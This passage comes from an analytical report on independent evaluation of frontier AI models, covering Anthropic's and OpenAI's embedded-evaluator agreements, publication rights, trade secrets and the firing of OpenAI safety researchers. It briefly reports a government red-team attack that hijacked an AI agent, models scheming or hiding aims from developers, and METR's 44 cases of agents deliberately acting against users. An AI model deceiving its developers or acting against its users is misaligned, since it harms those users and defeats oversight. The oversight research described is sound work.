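A licence also doesn't give evaluators a checkpoint, training records or computing power. If the law required audits without a right to these, developers could hire licensed evaluators and give them very little to examine. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive supports the plan for mandatory reviews. That support would mean more if OpenAI also accepted a strong legal right to access. The bill will impose no duties unless Congress passes it.

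### Testing by agreement with governments

Governments already test some models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built. It later tested the released version by attacking it.

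CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. Finding this attack took considerable skill, but early access had given CAISI's team time to learn how the system worked.

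A developer can also withhold voluntary access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The article cites the Financial Times, whose sources familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern inside the British government and the institute. The institute's staff still had the skills they had used to test Mythos Preview earlier in the year, but they could not examine the new model before its public release.

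### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but according to Reuters, the accord is one page long and contains no rules on how the evaluations should work. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't guarantee evaluators any information, access, compute or time, and it sets no standard for their competence.

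Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for broad access to the companies, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. The accord would help evaluators much more if companies adopted these conditions as its rules.

### Anthropic's three tiers

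Anthropic announced more specific terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

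Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge redactions, though they can't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The six METR employees at Anthropic have the third kind of access, including company hardware and office space. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

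Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what evaluators know. It compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because banks know their own risks better than outsiders do. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect, and an important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

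Anthropic has four requirements for good outside evaluation, according to Clubic. Evaluators need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. So Anthropic requires skill as well as access, even though its stated aim is to share more knowledge.

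The lowest tier doesn't meet all four requirements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says new evaluators should first learn how its models work and build a working relationship with the company. It says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights. This may be reasonable as a trial, but readers can't treat a published review at this tier as fully independent, since Anthropic could have blocked a more critical one.

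METR's access also has limits. It doesn't cover customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (how the model is built). CNA lists the same areas, including certain details of the architecture, among those Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. The agreement for METR's November assessment was broader and let Anthropic redact anything non-public. But Anthropic also regards details about training and computing power as trade secrets, so it's hard to tell how much more of that assessment the public would have seen under the new terms.

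### The choice of Accenture

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, not METR. When Anthropic named Accenture in September, the companies hadn't yet settled what Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that would lead the work, could see or how it would report its findings.

Tom's Guide reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation work. In their open letter, the evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own second requirement is that evaluators be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

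Even an excellent engineer may hesitate to publish a finding that could cost their employer a large contract, so the objection applies regardless of Faculty's skill. In a hypothetical case, a company that earns $1 million from evaluating a developer and $50 million from selling that developer's products would risk far more than its evaluation fee by offending the developer. There is no evidence that Faculty has softened any findings. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical" because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

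METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it still needs developers' permission to do the work it wants to do.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says assessors will get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

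Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
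- People could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

Testing a finished model isn't enough to check the first claim properly, and only OpenAI has the records needed to check the third. OpenAI will therefore give Apollo access to unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, along with tools and compute for Apollo's own tests. This is close to what Apollo asked for in its case for white-box access. Four months is also far longer than 20 business days.

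Of the other three organisations, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after post-training. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Critics object to how much OpenAI still controls. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of the outside teams and choose which staff they talk to. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Transluce will have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than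 METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its publisher is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord, and he calls the four organisations good choices. He hopes OpenAI will use this first phase as a step towards full access. OpenAI has said further embedded work will follow.

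Control over interviews matters because documents rarely include the reasons for the decisions they record. Suppose a training record shows that OpenAI removed 5,000 examples from a dataset. The engineer who removed them may know that a model had been learning to deceive its graders. If OpenAI selects a different engineer for the interview, Apollo may never find out.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent errors, since an engineer may misremember. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

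### Trade secrets, theft and misuse

Developers mainly worry that evaluators will reveal trade secrets. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic withheld its model architecture for the same reason, since evaluators may also work with other developers. Clubic reports that when the stakes justify it, Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details after an internal review.

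There is a real risk that outside evaluators will leak what they learn, but the companies already accept a similar risk with their own staff, who can leave for a competitor and will remember what they learned. Six evaluators add little to the number of people who could leak something. But employees don't usually work for two competitors at once, while METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

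One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but could make the shortage of evaluators worse. If ten people are qualified and each of four developers wants six, a ban would leave 14 of the 24 places empty. Evaluators would also lose the chance to compare how different companies train and monitor their models, which is a good way to learn.

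METR's arrangement with Anthropic instead separates people within METR. The six embedded employees work under binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their material, so the six can't freely ask those colleagues for help. Another measure under discussion would have company employees observe the embedded teams as they work. That might prevent leaks, but staff may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is watching.

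Criminals could do a lot of harm with a stolen helpful-only model, and METR's stolen key shows that evaluators can have weak security. But the Code allows developers to provide access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so outsiders can use such a model without taking it away. A developer that lets evaluators work on its premises can keep the weights on its own machines, stop the evaluators' accounts from copying files and record what they do. The evaluators would then need to trust the developer not to study their tests. Signatories to the Code promise not to do this without permission.

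The hardest disputes are about publication, because the information readers need to judge a risk may also help a competitor. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said that evaluators should control their own findings. Reuters' sources say that both companies were still seeking strict control over reports as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

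Even without a veto, a developer can influence what evaluators write. METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said their decisions about drafting and redactions were affected by a worry that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

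A legal right to access would reduce this pressure, because evaluators wouldn't have to please a developer to be invited back. Some pressure would remain if the developer could still choose which evaluator to hire.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on developers' staff being willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

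Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

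Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In their joint letter, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang thought the firings would teach the remaining staff that working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

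OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it encouraged such debate. In its full statement (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), it added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

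OpenAI didn't describe the violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they had been critical. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't fully happened, since OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month, though with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

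The effect on other staff may matter more to evaluators than who was right. An engineer who isn't sure what they may tell METR has a strong reason to say little. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would help, as would clear written rules about what staff may share and protection for those who follow them.

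## When would hiring close the gap, and when would access?

An outside evaluator would like to hire people like the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because they know a lot about how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models. But they can't bring the models with them, so an evaluator who hired them might still have nothing new to test.

### What a former employee brings

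A former employee loses access to the developer's systems immediately, but their knowledge of training methods stays current a little longer. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so someone who left in June would at best have known the plans for them. More general lessons, such as which rewards tend to make a model cheat, probably stay useful for several model generations. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly either kind of knowledge goes out of date.

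Confidentiality terms can also stop people who leave a lab from using what they remember. In 2024, Anthropic's terms for one outside contractor covered know-how, algorithms and research ideas, including anything he learned in conversation or by watching. Even after he left, he couldn't disclose any of this or use it for anyone else's benefit until it became widely known without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. He considered the terms standard, though employees' contracts may differ.

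The contract also described an exception in American law for people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It isn't clear that the exception would cover telling a new colleague at METR how a former employer trains its models.

Former employees can still help an evaluator ask better questions, because they can recognise which missing records or interviews matter, but they can't supply them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Balesni's account of asking colleagues why these talks were happening at all, when Sam Altman had already promised employee-like access. All three researchers later warned that OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators would make it easy to hide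 things.

Skill in designing tests and reading results probably lasts longer than inside knowledge of a company's models. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. What she knew about its models then is now mostly of historical interest, but METR, which she founded, still designs tests.

### The UK institute's team

The British government tried to build this kind of skill on a larger scale. It announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the institute's research director.

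UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, says AISI had built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams and planned to keep hiring. But AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a well-motivated attacker could get from a model.

Some of the institute's methods, such as rewriting prompts, adjusting a model's settings and building scaffolds, depend mainly on skill. Others, such as fine-tuning, also need access that the developer of a closed model has to grant.

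Evaluators also need time. The institute planned three levels of testing: automated tests, which would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting; tests with more manual work, which would take one to two weeks; and full expert testing, which could take several weeks. The institute called rigorous work on tight timelines a key challenge, especially before a model's release. Hiring can speed up some of this work, but a study of how people use a model takes time even with a large team.

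The institute also wanted to test models at more points in their development, for example when a model in training first surpassed the best existing ones, which only the developer can arrange. A larger team wouldn't have helped when Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Government evaluators have some information that developers' staff usually lack. The institute says that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about ways to cause harm and the people who might attempt it. A developer's biologist, for example, may know the model very well but have no access to intelligence about terrorist groups.

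### Greenblatt's contract with Anthropic

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the contractor whose confidentiality terms appear above, joined Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models, not to learn how to test them. He was studying whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme (hide its real aims from its developer) without much artificial prompting. He had already done almost all of the project at Redwood, but he expected inside access to let him improve and simplify some experiments and add new ones.

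Greenblatt's own skill did not change when he signed, so any immediate gain came from what Anthropic gave him. That included help from its staff, whose skill he could draw on only while working with them. He later said the project had gone extremely well, but it wasn't also run without the access, so we can't tell how much the access improved it. His earlier work at Redwood suggests that a skilled outsider could already get quite far.

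Greenblatt became a contractor because it was the most convenient arrangement. He got no shares in Anthropic and asked for as little pay as possible. He thought this kind of contract could help outside researchers avoid conflicts of interest and stop developers from controlling how people understood their work. But Anthropic's communications team did look over his announcement.

One critic replied that most of the conflict would remain, because anyone who hopes to get access again has a reason to criticise the company less. Greenblatt agreed that this was a concern for all research that depends on access, but thought that not working for the company or owning its shares removed a substantial part of the problem. They decided that their disagreement came down to intuition. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, later told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their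 good side". He thought short testing periods and limited connections to models resulted from this dependence.

### Which remedy for which task

Thurnherr and colleagues proposed nine criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation, including the skill and information it requires. The same approach helps in choosing between hiring and access, because the two can fail in different ways:

| Task | Able staff with ordinary access | Full access with too few able staff |
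|---|---|---|
| Checking a written safety case | They find weak arguments but can't check the facts | They have the records but miss the weak argument |
| Measuring a dangerous capability | They show the least a model can do | A poor scaffold still gives a low score |
| Explaining an incident | They can try to reproduce it but can't trace its cause | Most of the transcripts go unread |
| Finding a hidden aim | They may never trigger it | They can't interpret what they see inside the model |

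Hiring first usually makes sense for checking a safety case. METR found most of the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by knowing how surveys go wrong, and an evaluator could hire a survey specialist who had never worked at a developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes recruiting researchers from leading PhD programmes and hiring some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time.

But a safety case can depend on a fact that no reader could work out. In its report on AI agents inside four developers, METR judged that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because information about the models' architecture showed that the most capable ones couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A brilliant reviewer without that information would have to leave the question open. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic doesn't automatically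 include architecture. A useful compromise for this task would be to hire good reviewers and require the developer to answer their specific questions.

Measuring a dangerous capability depends more on access, especially when the result is reassuring. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model succeeds at 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If outsiders with the public version get 60%, the model has reached the threshold, and better access won't change that. If they get 30%, they don't know whether fine-tuning or a version without refusals would have raised the score to 50%. Evaluators can also overstate what a model can do by testing it on the same tasks they used to improve their methods, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

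More staff may not help if everyone shares one slow connection to the model. The 780 cybersecurity runs in the earlier cost estimate would use up to 39 billion tokens, at up to 50 million each. If a shared connection allowed 2 billion tokens a day, the runs would take up to 19.5 days, whether the team had three people or 30. Some testers told Axios they now get only days with a model before its release. Once testers have a good connection and enough time, hiring becomes more useful. A virologist, for example, could tell whether the model's answers are right.

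An incident investigation also needs access first, but it quickly runs short of people. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, who was on contract to METR, planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR reports that OpenAI invited them back twice, first after their initial report questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again after their second report pointed out that the data was incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

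The investigators' skill helped them get better access, because less careful investigators might not have noticed the gaps. The access also helped them correct a mistake. They had thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a shared project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people spending ten seconds on each message or file would have needed about 65 hours apiece, without reading any transcripts. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used an estimated $400,000 in free API credits. More investigators could have checked more of the agents' analysis, but they could not have examined the earlier incidents from training, which were out of scope.

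METR has plenty of other incidents to examine. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Assigning three people to each case for six days would take 792 person-days, or more than three years of work for one investigator. Full investigations would take longer. Better access would let METR start more investigations than it could finish.

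Finding a model's hidden aim is the clearest case where evaluators need both hiring and access. In the auditing games, white-box tools often helped little when the auditor didn't know how to use them, and good questions could fail if the aim never showed in conversation.

Access may also have to come earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders who wait for the release candidate may be too late. OpenAI's first agreement with Transluce lasts only six weeks, but the two organisations intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks, with more models and deeper access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four embedded assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, so the work needs a wider scope as well as more time.

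Developers also value the people who can do this work. Mowshowitz mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internal activity, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. An outside evaluator can spend years building such a team and then lose it to the company it evaluates.

### Security takes staff away from evaluation

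Deeper access also gives an evaluator more sensitive data to protect. METR divides its data into four levels of sensitivity. Outputs from public models are in the second level, and outputs from private models or models without their usual safeguards are in the third. The fourth covers secrets such as training methods, release dates and incidents inside a company.

In May 2026, financially motivated attackers tried to trick METR's staff into giving up passwords and used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses. METR thinks they may have been looking for access to frontier models. It turned off nearly all its public services and suspended its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. It has since paid for more help from security consultants and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Each new secret a developer shares can add to these security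 costs without adding anyone to the evaluation team.

Secrecy also keeps colleagues from helping one another. Under METR's rules, only the people assigned to evaluate a non-public model can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename and work on a secret copy of METR's software for each evaluation. METR says these measures limit the damage from a leak. But if METR hired someone from Anthropic who would immediately recognise a strange habit in a transcript from a non-public Claude model, that person couldn't look at the transcript unless they were assigned to the evaluation.

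The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once would make this harder. METR would need 24 evaluators to place six at each of four developers, and its entire staff, including policy and operations, recently numbered about 35. Each new access agreement would leave fewer evaluators for the others. A shorter waiting period between placements, or a ban limited to the most sensitive projects, would require fewer evaluators and still protect some secrets.

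*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluation, argues that evaluators' privacy and security matter as much as developers' but are often overlooked. A developer that learns a test's exact questions can train its model to pass. If the evaluator runs the test on its own machines to prevent this, it may also have to protect the developer's model there, which takes more security work.

### What the new money can buy

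METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that it could make excellent use of about $15 million in 2026, or about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in six months, nearly five times the $15 million estimate.

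Barnes had already said that METR's problem was finding talented people, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites her interview with Business Insider, which reported that METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Even if all 35 earned that much, their salaries would total about $17.6 million a year. The money raised would cover those salaries for four years, but not METR's other costs as well.

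METR has also hired people from developers. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names Joe Benton, from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, from Google DeepMind. Both presumably brought useful experience, but there is no public comparison of METR's work before and after they arrived. Its other recent hires suggest that METR doesn't think working at a developer is the only good preparation.

In 2024, Barnes thought developers' willingness to share access was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. Her 2026 view sounds different, but both may have been right. Developers have since opened more of their systems to METR, so a staff shortage that mattered little when there wasn't much to examine now matters a lot. In 2026 she was also comparing talent with money, which doesn't show whether talent is scarcer than access.

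Governments may run into the same shortage. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, thinks the EU AI Office has the mandate to enforce safety standards on AI manipulation but lacks the capacity. The charity proposed giving $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI as part of an effort by non-profits to help the office. Founders Pledge was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress the shortage.

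The $71 million is meant to support research on subjects such as AI incidents, monitoring and the automation of AI research. The plans don't separate spending on people from spending on compute. But AI companies give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its donors can therefore pay mostly for people, while developers cover much of the cost of running models.

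METR could use its new money to replace some of those tokens. $71 million would cover the API use for about 177 investigations like the one at OpenAI, at $400,000 each. METR would then depend less on developers when it tests public models, but the money wouldn't give it access to an unreleased model that a developer won't share.
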